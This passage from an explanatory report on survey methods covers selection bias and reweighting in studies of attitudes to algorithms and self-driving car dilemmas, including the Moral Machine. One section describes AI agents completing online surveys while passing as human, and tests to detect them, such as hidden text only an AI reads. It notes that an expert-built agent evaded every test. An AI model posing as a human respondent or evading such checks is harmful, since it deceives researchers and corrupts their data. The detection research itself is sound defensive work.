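Waldman and Martin argued that the effects of changing a scenario's details can generalise beyond the sample even when overall figures, such as the share of people who approve of an algorithm, do not. Researchers assign the details at random, so any surplus of technology enthusiasts appears on both sides of the comparison.

Meng's identity also covers this case. Let G stand for how much the detail changes a given person's answer, instead of for the answer itself. The error of the estimated effect (apart from chance) is then:

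error = correlation between taking part and a person's response to the detail × √((1−f)/f) × spread of those responses

If everyone responds equally to the detail, the spread is zero and so is the error, whoever volunteers. If people respond differently, the estimate is biased only if taking part is related to how strongly they respond.

In an invented example, 20% of the population but 60% of the volunteers are keen on technology.

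| | Keen people | Everyone else | Volunteers | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve of the algorithm without review | 80% | 30% | 60% | 40% |
| Effect of review, if both groups respond alike | +10 | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Effect of review, if they respond differently | +10 | +30 | +18 | +26 |

The volunteer sample overestimates approval by 20 points. Its estimate of how much review changes approval is correct if people who trust the technology and people who distrust it respond to review alike, but is too low by almost a third if review matters more to those who distrust it.

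This distinction protects the Moral Machine much less than it protects most experiments. When people must choose between a younger and an older group, their response to age is their opinion about whether age should count. If people who favour the young are more likely to visit the site, the estimated effect of age will be too large.

We can still calculate how strong the selection would have to be to reverse a result. Visitors spared the younger group in about 74.5% of age dilemmas. If the population were evenly divided, people who would spare the young would have to be 2.9 times as likely to take part as people who would spare the old (74.5/25.5), which is hard to believe. But the preference for staying on course, with an AMCE of 0.06, corresponds to only 53% of decisions, so people who favour staying on course would need to be just 13% likelier to take part (53/47 = 1.13). The size of a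 preference is less certain than its direction: in the imagined country, a correlation of 0.005 would mean that the true AMCE was about 0.38 when the volunteers' was 0.49.

### Do effects carry over from one sample to another?

Researchers have tested whether results from volunteers generalise by running the same survey experiment on different samples. In *The Generalizability of Survey Experiments*, Mullinix, Leeper and colleagues (2015) repeated 20 experiments and found a correlation of 0.75 between the effects on Mechanical Turk and those in national probability samples. Krupnikov and Levine found weaker agreement in *Cross-sample comparisons and external validity* (2014), which compared Mechanical Turk with a panel from the polling company YouGov. The correlation was only 0.41 when they expected a detail to affect some groups more than others.

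Results from Mechanical Turk and nationally representative samples may agree closely because people all respond similarly, or because their responses differ for reasons unrelated to whether they join Mechanical Turk. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, tried to distinguish these explanations using 27 pairs of experiments, with one in each pair run on a nationally representative sample and the other on Mechanical Turk. They estimated the effects separately for groups defined by age, education, sex, race, ideology and party.

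The two versions gave significantly different effects in 59 of 393 comparisons, or 15%, which is three times the rate expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold. But no effect was clearly positive in one sample and clearly negative in the other. Within each experiment, most groups' effects were close to the overall average, so Coppock and colleagues concluded that people mostly respond alike.

Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018) report a total of 101,745 survey responses. *Errata on Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018)* (2026) states that this total counts some people several times and that the analysis used 69,599 observations. The correction does not change any of the estimates. Coppock and colleagues warn that many of their groups were small, so the comparisons could have missed modest differences.

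The results are reassuring for a typical experiment on an opt-in panel, such as one that tests whether human oversight makes an algorithm seem more legitimate. They are much weaker evidence about moral judgements of machines. The 27 experiments mostly tested what changes people's social and political attitudes, and none were conjoint experiments, the kind most similar to the Moral Machine. All the participants were Americans answering online. Interest in technology was not among the six traits. Two groups can also have the same average response even if the individuals in them differ a great deal.

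The volunteers also differ in why they take part. People join Mechanical Turk to earn money from all sorts of tasks, so their reasons for joining have little to do with the subject of any one experiment. Many visitors to the Moral Machine came because they were interested in whom a self-driving car should kill, and that interest could easily affect how they judge the dilemmas.

### What reweighting can and cannot repair

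Suppose the invented example has 800 volunteers, 500 men and 300 women, while the population is half men and half women.

| | Volunteers | Approve | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 330 (66%) | 50% |
| Women | 300 | 150 (50%) | 50% |
| Total | 800 | 480 (60%) | 100% |

Post-stratification by sex gives 0.5 × 66 + 0.5 × 50 = 58%. This is the same as giving each man's answer a weight of 0.8 and each woman's a weight of 1.33. Unequal weights make the result somewhat less precise, because it depends more heavily on fewer people. Under the standard formula, the estimate from these 800 answers is as precise as one from 750 equally weighted answers.

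The true figure is 40%, so the correction removed 2 points of a 20-point error. The other 18 points arise because people who are keen on technology are six times as likely to take part as others. In this population, 30% of men and 10% of women are keen, but among volunteers the shares are 72% and 40%. Keen people of either sex approve 80% of the time, and others 30%. Male volunteers therefore approve 66% of the time, compared with 45% for all men, and female volunteers approve 50% of the time, compared with 35% for all women. Reweighting by sex corrects the proportions of men and women but leaves keen people overrepresented within each sex.

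If the survey had asked about interest in technology, and the researchers knew that 20% of the population was keen, they could have reweighted by interest instead. That gives 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 30 = 40%, which is the correct figure. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) reports that the choice of traits to adjust for matters more than the choice of statistical model.

In a real example, the vaccination surveys, the Facebook survey's error came partly from not weighting by education or race. People without a college degree were less likely to have had the vaccine and were underrepresented in its sample. But the Household Pulse weighted by both and still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points. Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one wave of the Axios-Ipsos survey by age and sex only, roughly as the Facebook survey did. The result was 2 points too high, compared with 11 for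 the Facebook survey in the same period. Most of the difference therefore came from how the surveys found their respondents, and weighting could not make up for it.

### Multilevel regression with post-stratification

Adjusting for more traits soon leaves too few people in each group. The Moral Machine's reweighting of its American sample used 300 groups, and 20 of them were empty. Dividing those groups again by state would make 15,000, most with hardly anyone in them.

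Multilevel regression with post-stratification is the usual way round this problem. *Bounding MrP* (2026) describes its two steps:

1. The researcher fits a model that predicts the answer in every cell from its traits. A cell with many respondents keeps roughly its own average, while the model pulls a cell with few respondents towards what similar people said.
2. The researcher multiplies each cell's prediction by the cell's share of the population, usually from a census, and adds up the results.

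A simplified version of the first step treats the general pattern as if it were 18 extra respondents in each cell. Suppose the pattern predicts 50% approval. If a cell has two people and both approve, its estimate is (2 × 100 + 18 × 50)/20 = 55% instead of 100%. If a cell has 162 people and 70% of them approve, its estimate is (162 × 70 + 18 × 50)/180 = 68%, close to its own average. A real model estimates from the data how strongly to pull each cell toward the general pattern.

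This makes much better use of thin data, but like simple reweighting, it still assumes that participants think like the non-participants in their cell. In the invented example, the model would predict about 66% for men and 50% for women, giving the same wrong total of 58%. *Statistical Inference with Nonignorable Non-Probability Survey Samples* (2024) warns that adjusted estimates are typically biased when taking part still depends on the answer after the adjustment. *Post-stratified importance sampling* (2026) calls the assumption non-testable. A researcher can check whether the model fits the people who answered, but has no answers from the others.

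Correcting a volunteer sample can change an estimate greatly, even when nobody can confirm that the corrected figure is right. Giordano, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification*, reanalysed a survey of volunteers from Twitter about whether women change their surname when they marry. Of 4,364 women married to men, 46% had kept their own. After they adjusted for age, education, state and decade of marriage, the estimate for the whole country fell to 29%. Raking, a simpler method that adjusts the weights until the total for each trait matches the population, gave 26%.

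Both methods moved the estimate far in the same direction, so the Twitter sample was clearly unusual in its age, education or other measured traits. But both adjust for the same traits and make the same assumption about everything else, so their rough agreement is not independent evidence that the answer is between 26% and 29%. Giordano and colleagues say the assumption is plausible only to the extent that those four traits fully capture a woman's decision. Someone who answers a Twitter survey about married names may well have stronger views on them than another woman of the same age and education.

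Researchers can sometimes use a small random sample to measure a trait that the census doesn't. They could ask its members how interested they are in technology, then reweight a large group of volunteers to match. This would have solved the problem in the invented example, where volunteers differed from other people only in their interest in technology. However, researchers who have paid for a random sample can also ask its members the moral question directly.

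## What changes when the sample is drawn to match a population

Habla, Kataria and colleagues (2024) put a crash dilemma to a sample of Swedes selected to match the country's adults on sex, age and education. In *Should it stay, or swerve?* they contrast this sample with the Moral Machine's, which they say may suffer from self-selection. Most members of their panel had also volunteered, but for surveys in general rather than for one about cars. The Swedish dilemma also differed from the Moral Machine's in ways that make the results hard to compare.

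### A Swedish survey of crash dilemmas

In spring 2017, respondents read about a self-driving car travelling at the speed limit when a huge rock falls into its path, too close for the car to stop. Continuing would kill everyone inside, while swerving would kill everyone on a pedestrian crossing. Each respondent saw ten combinations of one to five passengers and one to five pedestrians, and decided for each how the car should be programmed. The instructions told them to judge as impartial spectators, not as people in the car or on the road.

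The researchers randomly gave each person one of three versions. In the control version, everyone is an adult of the same age and the pedestrians are crossing legally. In the second, the pedestrians are crossing on red. In the third, they are ten-year-old children crossing legally. Altogether, 1,317 people made 12,815 choices.

| | Control | Crossing on red | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that sacrificed the passengers | 78% | 61% | 89% |
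| Choices that saved the larger group, where sizes differed | 67% | 66% | 64% |
| People who always sacrificed the passengers | 53% | 36% | 66% |
| People who always sacrificed the pedestrians | 8% | 22% | 3% |
| People who always saved the larger group | 24% | 23% | 13% |

The last three rows give shares of people, which the Moral Machine's published averages do not. About two-thirds of choices saved the larger group, but only 20% of respondents across the three versions saved it every time. Many of the other respondents' choices saved the larger group by coincidence. Someone who always spares the pedestrians, for example, will save the larger group about half the time, because pedestrians outnumber passengers about as often as the reverse. A regulator who took 67% as the share of Swedes who always want cars to minimise deaths would greatly overestimate it.

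Habla and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to estimate how the average respondent traded passengers against pedestrians. In the control version, one more pedestrian counted about as much as one more passenger. But killing any pedestrian at all carried a large extra cost. With one pedestrian on the road, the average respondent wanted the car to continue if it held three passengers and to swerve if it held four. A second pedestrian changed the decision back. A simple rule with an illustrative penalty of 2.5 reproduces this pattern:

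cost of swerving, in passengers' lives ≈ 2.5 + number of pedestrians

One pedestrian counts as much as 3.5 passengers, and two count as much as 4.5, so with two pedestrians even a car with four passengers should continue. The average respondent was indifferent at two passengers when the pedestrian was crossing on red, and at six when the pedestrian was a child.

### Why 78% cannot be set beside an AMCE

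Visitors to the Moral Machine had only a weak preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers, the second smallest of the nine effects. The Swedish 78% looks much stronger, since it converts to a difference of 56 points (78 − 22), or 0.56 on the AMCE scale, which is larger than the Moral Machine's 0.49 for age.

The converted figures are on the same scale, but they come from different questions. In the Swedish dilemma, sparing the pedestrians always meant staying on course, so the 0.56 combines concern for pedestrians with reluctance to have a car swerve into somebody. The Moral Machine varied the car's course separately from who was spared. The pedestrians in the Swedish control version were blameless, while some of those in the Moral Machine were crossing illegally. The 78% also depends on the combinations of passengers and pedestrians that respondents saw, and would probably have been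 lower with more full cars and lone pedestrians.

The differences between the three versions are more like AMCEs, because the researchers assigned the versions at random. Crossing on red reduced the share of choices that spared the pedestrians by 17 points, and replacing the adults with children raised it by 11. The 11-point rise does not show that Swedes care much less about age than Moral Machine visitors do, because the two groups in the Moral Machine's age dilemmas were the same size, whereas the Swedish respondents usually had to consider unequal numbers as well. Also, 78% of choices already spared adult pedestrians, so the share could rise by at most 22 points, and it rose by half of that.

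Both sets of participants favoured young people, larger groups and people who crossed legally, and participants in Bigman and Gray's quota samples gave forced-choice answers that matched the Moral Machine's. These preferences are therefore unlikely to be peculiar to people who seek out a website about fatal accidents. Their strength in the general population is much less certain, because the Swedish survey did not repeat the Moral Machine's dilemmas.

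### How representative the Swedish sample was

Habla and colleagues invited 2,500 members of the Citizen Panel, an online panel run by the University of Gothenburg. The car study was one of five in a round of surveys sent to 11,500 members. Martinsson, Andreasson and Markstedt (2017) report in *Technical report LORE Citizen Panel 24* that 86% of those members had signed up on their own initiative and 14% came from random samples. *2.6 Sweden* describes how the panel's first large recruitment drive relied mainly on social media advertising during the 2010 election campaign. Random samples followed from 2012. Volunteers still make up 75% of the panel, according to *Swedish Citizen Panel Probability-based Recruitment Winter 2025* by the SOM Institute (2026), which now runs it.

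The car study's sample is therefore closer to a quota sample than to a probability sample. Matching did make the sample more like the population. In the whole round, 54% of members had spent more than three years at university, but in the car study 23% had spent three years or more, compared with 18% of Swedes. Car-study respondents were also close to the national figures for age and driving licences. Their incomes were higher than the average Swede's, though the researchers had to estimate them from broad bands. Only 2% were unemployed, compared with 7% nationally.

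The matching did not cover political interest, and the panel is far from typical in this respect. In the whole round, 90% of members were very or rather interested in politics and 1% were not at all interested. The response rate was also lower among the uninterested members (46%) than among the very interested (72%).

People's interest in politics may have little to do with their views on whom a car should spare. Like Mechanical Turk workers, the panel's members did not join because of an interest in car accidents. This is an advantage over the Moral Machine, even though most of the panel were volunteers.

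Although 1,458 people finished the questionnaire, only 1,317 judged any of the dilemma's ten combinations, so at least 141 left all ten blank. Some of them may have objected to choosing who dies, and the percentages don't reflect what they would have wanted.

### Sharing out risk instead of choosing victims

Real cars can rarely predict with certainty who will die, a point made in almost every critical discussion of crash dilemmas, as Krügel (2024) notes in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*. In everyday traffic, a car that moves slightly to one side makes a collision less likely for one road user and more likely for another. *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025) reports a survey of almost 11,000 people in eight countries on how self-driving cars should distribute such risks.

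In an invented example, an empty self-driving car travels between a car with five people in it and a car with one. If it hits either car, everyone in that car dies.

| Per million trips | Hits the car with five | Hits the car with one | Collisions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in the middle | 2 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Moves towards the car with one | 1 | 4 | 5 | 9 |

Keeping the car in the middle minimises collisions, but someone who also cares how bad a collision is may accept one more collision in exchange for three fewer deaths. In all eight countries, the vast majority of participants were willing to accept a higher chance of a collision to take severity into account. The balance they struck hardly differed between countries.

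Krügel and Uhl also looked for the "social dilemma" found in earlier studies of Mechanical Turk workers, who approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more pedestrians but did not want to buy one. They did not find this conflict in any country when they asked about everyday risks. Participants gave cyclists no more protection than their greater vulnerability called for.

Krügel and Uhl conclude that countries will find it easier to agree about risk than about crashes. The Moral Machine, by contrast, grouped countries into three clusters, though these differed mostly in degree. The closer agreement cannot be attributed to better sampling, because the question changed along with the participants. People may find it easier to agree when they don't have to choose a victim.

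### Algorithms in banks, job centres and prisons

*Humans versus machines* (Kern, Gerdon and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of a probability sample about algorithms that make decisions about people. The sample came from the German Internet Panel, which draws its members at random from people aged 16 to 75 in private households. The panel recruited members face to face in 2012 and 2014 and by post in 2018. In the first two rounds, it gave a simple laptop or tablet to people who had no computer or internet access, a group that an opt-in panel cannot reach. About a third of the members invited in July 2021 did not complete the survey, and 3,930 people gave usable fairness ratings.

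Each person judged four imagined cases, one each about a bank, an employer, a prison and an employment agency. The researchers varied three details:

- The decision either helped someone, for example by offering support to a jobseeker, or hurt them, for example by cutting their benefits.
- The program either used only closely related data or also used information about the person from the internet.
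- The program decided alone, recommended a decision to an employee, or only supplied information to an employee who decided.

Each setting has 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 versions except the prison, which has 6 because the researchers considered a harmful decision there too problematic to show people and used only early release. The total is 12 × 3 + 6 = 42.

Respondents more often rated a decision "not at all" or "a little" fair than "somewhat" or "very" fair. They considered programs that decided alone less fair than the other two arrangements, which they rated about equally. The objection to full automation was strongest for employers and prisons. Using internet data lowered the ratings. Harmful decisions also lowered them for employers and employment agencies, but not for banks. Even the arrangement with the most human involvement used a computer program, so the survey cannot show how Germans would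 compare an algorithm with an unaided official.

These results resemble those from paid panels. Waldman and Martin's American respondents also preferred programs with human oversight, and Bosri and colleagues' Prolific participants rated an employee well above an AI for hiring but not for insurance. The questions differed too much to compare the percentages. But both paid American respondents and a random sample of Germans preferred human involvement, and in both groups the preference depended on the setting.

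Even when a sample is random, answers to one question may not hold for others. *The Human Must Remain the Central Focus* (Szafran and Bach, 2024) describes a survey by Helberger and colleagues that asked 958 Dutch adults whether an AI or a human would make the fairer decision, without specifying a setting. Overall, they favoured the AI. In six experiments on decisions within organisations, *For Me or Against Me?* found that people who received an unfavourable decision considered it fairer from an AI than from a human, because they saw the AI as unemotional. In an experiment with 4,250 participants, Henning and Langenbach (2024) found that sufficiently individual reasons largely closed the gap in perceived fairness between automated and human decisions by public bodies.

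Szafran and Bach analysed 3,697 written explanations that members of the German panel gave for their ratings in the July 2021 survey. They sorted the reasons into 23 codes under four themes: the human side of decision-making, shortcomings of the data, the social impact of AI, and the properties of AI. These explanations matter because people can give the same low rating for reasons that call for different remedies. Better data might satisfy someone who thinks an employer's program has too little information about applicants, but not someone who thinks a human should make the decision.

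### Which people differ, and how much

In the German survey, people over 60 rated the bank's decisions as less fair than younger people did, and women rated the employer's decisions slightly lower than men did. Neither difference depended much on whether a person or a program made the decision. Kern and colleagues suggest that older people and women may expect to lose out in these settings, but warn against overinterpreting uncertain estimates. People who worried more about their privacy gave lower ratings for banks, employers and employment agencies. In the prison case, they objected more strongly to a program that decided alone.

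If men and women differ only modestly, balancing a sample by sex changes the overall result little. Suppose women's approval of a system were 5 points lower than men's. In a sample that was 27% women, like the Moral Machine visitors who gave their sex, overall approval would be just over 1 point higher (0.23 × 5) than in a sample that was half women.

But once Kern and colleagues had accounted for the details of the cases, about half of the remaining variation in ratings came from consistent differences between respondents. Some people tend to find computer-assisted decisions fair whatever the setting, while others tend to find them unfair. Matching a sample to the census on age and sex would not balance these groups. People also varied in how much they minded a program deciding alone, so the effect of human involvement could also depend on who answers.

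The German survey is also five years old. Its respondents answered 16 months before the release of ChatGPT, and many people have since gained far more experience of AI. Their views may have changed in either direction.

### Repeat participants and careless answers

Researchers who study algorithmic fairness still commonly use paid opt-in panels. Panel members take many surveys, so they may have seen similar questions before. Even in the Swedish car study, 36% of respondents had already heard of such dilemmas.

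The same person may also take part in several rounds of one study. *Derivation of a 3-Item Patient Health Questionnaire as a Shortened Survey*, a study of depression that used commercial panels in 2023 and 2024, kept only each person's first visit. Earlier work with the same surveys had found that including repeat visits made little difference. That is reassuring for questions about symptoms, but repeat visits may matter more for moral dilemmas if people remember their earlier choices and try to be consistent.

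Some panel members click through a survey without reading it. Random clicking pulls the share of yes answers to a yes-or-no question towards 50% and makes the effects of a scenario's details look smaller. Researchers therefore include attention checks, such as an instruction to select a particular answer. *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity* used a two-step check in 2021, partly because other researchers had reported growing inattention on Lucid, a marketplace for survey respondents.

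### Answers written by AI

Attention checks catch careless people, but a language model can follow complicated instructions, as *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* (2026) points out. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* (2024) says that the best practice for catching bots was to ask respondents to explain an answer in their own words, until language models learned to write plausible explanations. In 2025, Westwood built an AI agent that gave coherent answers to a whole survey and passed both his attention check and his tests for AI.

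In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how common AI agents are among survey respondents. They tried 12 detection tests on 211 people who took a survey in person and on several AI agents. Many people failed some of the tests, so the researchers kept five that people rarely failed and agents often did. The most effective one checked for unnatural typing, such as perfectly evenly timed keystrokes. Others used questions that an AI can answer but hardly any human can, and instructions in transparent text that only an AI would read.

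They then gave the survey to between 76 and 205 respondents on each of seven platforms and counted everyone who failed at least one of the five tests.

| Source of respondents | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|
| In person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |

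Prolific's failure rate was not significantly different from the rate among people tested in person. Some failures elsewhere may also have come from people who looked up answers or pasted text. However, an agent designed by an expert with full knowledge of the tests passed every test it tried to pass. It took 22.5 minutes, compared with about 8 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Using such an agent would lose money at present, but cheaper models would weaken this protection.

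How much AI answers distort a scenario study depends on how they differ from people's. Suppose half of the human respondents approve of an algorithm and AI agents give approving answers 90% of the time. If 6% of the answers come from agents, measured approval rises from 50% to 52.4%. If 41% do, it rises to 66.4%. Random assignment does not prevent distortion. If human oversight raises people's ratings by 11 points but does not change agents' ratings, the measured effect will be only 6.5 points in a sample with 41% agents. If agents' ratings rose by more than people's, the measured effect would be too large.

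Zhang and colleagues found a distortion of this kind when they asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Respondents who failed the tests rated it 2.47 on average, and those who passed rated it 1.04. Removing those who failed lowered the Mechanical Turk average from 2.33 to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average. This question was especially prone to distortion because people who let an AI take their surveys presumably see little wrong with it. But people who rely heavily on AI may also be more willing to accept automated decisions.

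A person can also take a survey honestly but use a chatbot to help write the answers, which Zhang and colleagues' tests may miss. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) reports a pilot on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. They may not all have used AI, but the figure suggests that written answers are at much greater risk than Prolific's 6% failure rate implies. The German explanations that Szafran and Bach studied are more trustworthy in this respect because people wrote them in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Random recruitment would give less protection today because, although it makes it hard for one person to open many accounts, a genuine member can still paste in a chatbot's answer.

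### Replacing respondents with language models

Some researchers have proposed using language models in place of survey respondents. The researcher gives a model a description of a person, such as a 60-year-old woman with a university degree, and asks it to answer as that person would. Thousands of answers cost very little, and the researcher can match the invented people to the census exactly.

*Simulating Public Opinion* (2025) describes an early test that used OpinionQA, a dataset built from American opinion polls, to compare language models' answers with those of 60 demographic groups. The models' own answers matched the groups' answers badly, and telling a model to answer as a member of a group helped only modestly. The paper argues that traits such as age and sex often provide too little information, and adds people's attitudes and moral views to the descriptions given to the models.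 The German survey supports this argument, since respondents' judgements varied far more than their age and sex could explain.

Richer descriptions of simulated respondents are harder to match to a population. A census shows how many women of 60 have a degree, but researchers would need a good survey of real people to learn how many of those women distrust computers or think that rules matter more than outcomes. Newer models may imitate people much better than the early ones did, but adding more simulated answers, like adding more volunteers, does not correct an error they all share. Researchers can check a simulation against an existing poll, but they would still have to ask people about a new kind of automated decision that no poll has covered.

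## How the story and the answer options shape the judgement

Visitors to the Moral Machine could not say that a self-driving car should ignore people's age or sex. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, offered some people this as a third option, and most chose it.

In April 2019, researchers recruited 3,003 people through Prolific, in samples that roughly matched the adults of the United States and the United Kingdom on age, gender and ethnicity. They randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group had to choose between two rules for self-driving cars, such as killing men to save women or killing women to save men. The other group could also choose to treat the lives of men and women equally. In the first group, 87.7% chose to save women, but when equal treatment was an option, 97.9% chose it.

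This gap comes from the question, because random assignment made the two groups otherwise alike. The forced-choice group favoured the same sides as the Moral Machine's volunteers, so the sample does not explain the gap either.

Both studies found a preference for women, but it was stronger in Bigman and Gray's. Their split of 87.7% to 12.3% is a difference of 75 points, whereas the Moral Machine's AMCE for sex was smaller than the 0.49 it found for age. Bigman and Gray asked about sex alone, while the Moral Machine varied other details as well. Someone who would use sex only to break a tie will choose women every time when asked about sex alone, but much less often when other details differ too. The 97.9% figure suggests that hardly anyone wanted even this tie-breaker once they could decline to choose.

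Bigman and Gray excluded 647 participants, or 22%, for failing at least one of three attention checks. One check asked whether the participant had been able to choose equal treatment. People who chose it are probably more likely to remember that option, so this check may have inflated the share choosing equal treatment. But even if 22% of the group with three options failed, and all of them had chosen men or women, 76% of the group (0.78 × 97.9%) would still have chosen equal treatment.

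Two further studies used American workers on Mechanical Turk. In study 2, the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering their personal features. After 157 people who failed attention checks were excluded, 92.6% chose this option for sex, 88.8% for fitness and 84.7% for social status. When the choice involved people crossing the road illegally, however, 53.1% wanted the car to spare those who obeyed the law.

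In study 3, 993 people (after 16 exclusions) chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as how many people would die and whether the car would have to swerve. The other's also depended on personal features such as age, sex and status. Most people (89.9%) chose the first car. But the question grouped the personal features together, so someone who wanted cars to spare children but was appalled by ranking people according to status had to accept both or reject both.

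Bigman and Gray also ask what would have happened if the Moral Machine had made visitors choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might well have revealed a racial bias, but that would not mean people want to share the road with cars that discriminate by race. They think the same reasoning applies to age, sex and status.

### The Moral Machine team's reply

In their 2020 reply to Bigman and Gray, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues accept that visitors could not explicitly ask for equal treatment, but point out that a visitor who thought age irrelevant could ignore it when choosing. If millions had done so, the effect of age would have been close to zero and ranked last of the nine effects.

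Even with an AMCE of 0.49, up to about half of visitors could have ignored age. Far more of Bigman and Gray's participants, about 80%, wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally. Either the two sets of people differ, or some people let age count when they compare two groups but reject it as a general rule. Awad and colleagues think people's preferences here may be fragmented and inconsistent because they have not yet settled.

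They also object to Bigman and Gray's wording. The first two options specified whom the car would kill, but the third omitted the word "kill", which made it sound more attractive. It could have said, just as accurately, that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". They note that the wording in study 2 was less favourable than in study 1, and that the share choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. This supports their objection, but less strongly than a randomised test would, because the participants also changed, from quota samples in two countries to Mechanical Turk workers in one.

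Their own evidence comes from an unpublished part of the Moral Machine. After 13 dilemmas, visitors could open a page with nine sliders, one for each factor. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and a visitor who wanted equal treatment could put it in the middle. The researchers analysed the answers of 585,531 users:

- For species, number, age and lawfulness, the most common position was not the middle, which agrees with the strong preferences in the dilemmas.
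- For sex, fitness, passengers against pedestrians, and staying on course, the most common position was the middle, which agrees with the weak preferences.
- For social status, users had favoured high-status people in the dilemmas but most commonly put the slider in the middle.

Awad and colleagues accept that the status result shows the value of letting people ask for equal treatment. Visitors' choices may reveal a bias that those visitors would not want a car to act on.

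However, each slider started at a rough estimate of the user's preference, based on the choices they had just made. People often leave a slider near where they find it, so some of the agreement between sliders and dilemmas may come from the starting positions. The researchers repeated the analysis using only the sliders that users had moved and found the same pattern. This helps, but users may have moved some of those sliders only slightly. Random starting positions would have shown how much the starting positions mattered. The result on status is the most convincing of the nine because many users must have moved the slider away from its starting point to produce it.

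### What equal treatment would mean in a car

An engineer could program a car to "treat their lives equally" in more than one way. If the car must hit either a man or a woman, it could choose at random, which gives both the same chance of survival. It could also stay on course and hit whoever is in the way, which ignores sex but gives that person no chance of survival. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) argue that people who ask for equality mostly want impartiality, meaning only that personal characteristics must not influence the decision. That requirement excludes some reasons for hitting one person rather than the other, but the car still needs a rule for choosing between them.

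The possible rules can give very different results. If one path kills one person and the other kills three, choosing at random gives the three the same chance of survival as the one. Suppose a car will hit a mother and her child if it stays on course, only the child if it swerves left, and only the mother if it swerves right. If the rule is to stay on course, both die. If the rule is to save the most lives, the car must swerve, but the rule doesn't determine which way. Paulo and colleagues suggest combining rules, for example by choosing at random between the two paths that kill only one person.

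In November 2023, 102 people on Prolific responded to three dilemmas about whom to save: a man or a woman, a doctor or a homeless person, and a child or an elderly person. They saw each dilemma three times, with inaction, random choice or alternating between the two victims as the impartial third option. They chose the impartial option 76% of the time when it was inaction, 67% when it was random choice and 61% when it was alternation. Across all three versions, they chose it in 89.5% of cases for sex, 73.5% for status and only 41.2% for age. In the other 58.8% of age cases, they saved the child.

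| Third option | Respondents | Chose it for sex | Chose it for age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat their lives equally (Bigman and Gray, study 1) | 1,223 | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Ignore personal features (Bigman and Gray, study 2) | 843 | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Inaction, random choice or alternation (Paulo and colleagues) | 102 | 89.5% | 41.2% |

Most people want cars to ignore sex, however researchers describe the alternative. Whether most people want cars to ignore age depends on the description. Some of the difference may be due to the samples, and the last figure comes from only 102 people, so chance alone could move it by up to ten points either way. But Paulo and colleagues' alternation option spelled out that the car would kill people, which addresses the complaint about Bigman and Gray's wording. Support for ignoring age was much lower than in either earlier study, so the Moral Machine team looks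 right to reply that many people do want cars to favour children.

The ranking of the three rules is less certain. Every participant saw all three, with a note that the options might look similar but were not identical. This probably made people think harder about the differences than if they had seen only one. Paulo and colleagues also cite experiments by De Freitas and Cikara (2021) in which people were less outraged by a car that kills at random than by one that deliberately kills a particular group. They suspect that people like random choice mainly because it is impartial, which would explain why inaction can be more popular when both are available. Other researchers have tested random choice with real stakes as well as imagined ones.

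### Whose place the respondent takes

People can approve of self-sacrificing cars but be unwilling to buy one, as in the experiments that Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan published in 2016. These answers don't contradict each other, because one is about what is right and the other is about what to buy. People also answer the first question as citizens and the second as customers.

Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, changed only the role that participants imagined themselves in. They ran four online experiments in Germany with 312 to 388 people each, two with mostly young people recruited on campus and online and two with members of a commercial panel. They randomly assigned participants to imagine being a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. Everyone then saw simple overhead sketches of a car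 that had to hit either an obstacle, killing those inside, or the people on the road. Two experiments had one passenger and up to ten pedestrians, and the other two had one pedestrian and up to ten passengers.

In all four experiments, participants in the pedestrian role were the most willing to sacrifice the car's passengers, and those in the passenger role were the least willing. The number of people at risk also mattered, and most participants in every role would sacrifice one passenger to save two or more pedestrians. In the panel experiments, observers' answers did not differ clearly from those of the pedestrian group when five or ten pedestrians were in danger, or from those of the passenger group when the car held two or more people.

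The large surveys provide evidence of what bystanders want. Habla and colleagues told their Swedish respondents to judge as impartial spectators, and visitors to the Moral Machine looked at both outcomes as outsiders. When many lives are at stake on one side, a bystander's view may be close to that of the people on that side but differ from that of the person on the other.

The effect can also be small. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of 807 Americans on Prolific about a car that must kill one pedestrian or one passenger. Of the people who imagined being the pedestrian, 22.8% chose to sacrifice the pedestrian, compared with 30.7% of observers. Among those who imagined being the passenger, the figure was 32.4%, so most still chose their own death. In a second study, the researchers reversed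 the car's path so that it would kill the passenger unless it swerved, and found no clear difference.

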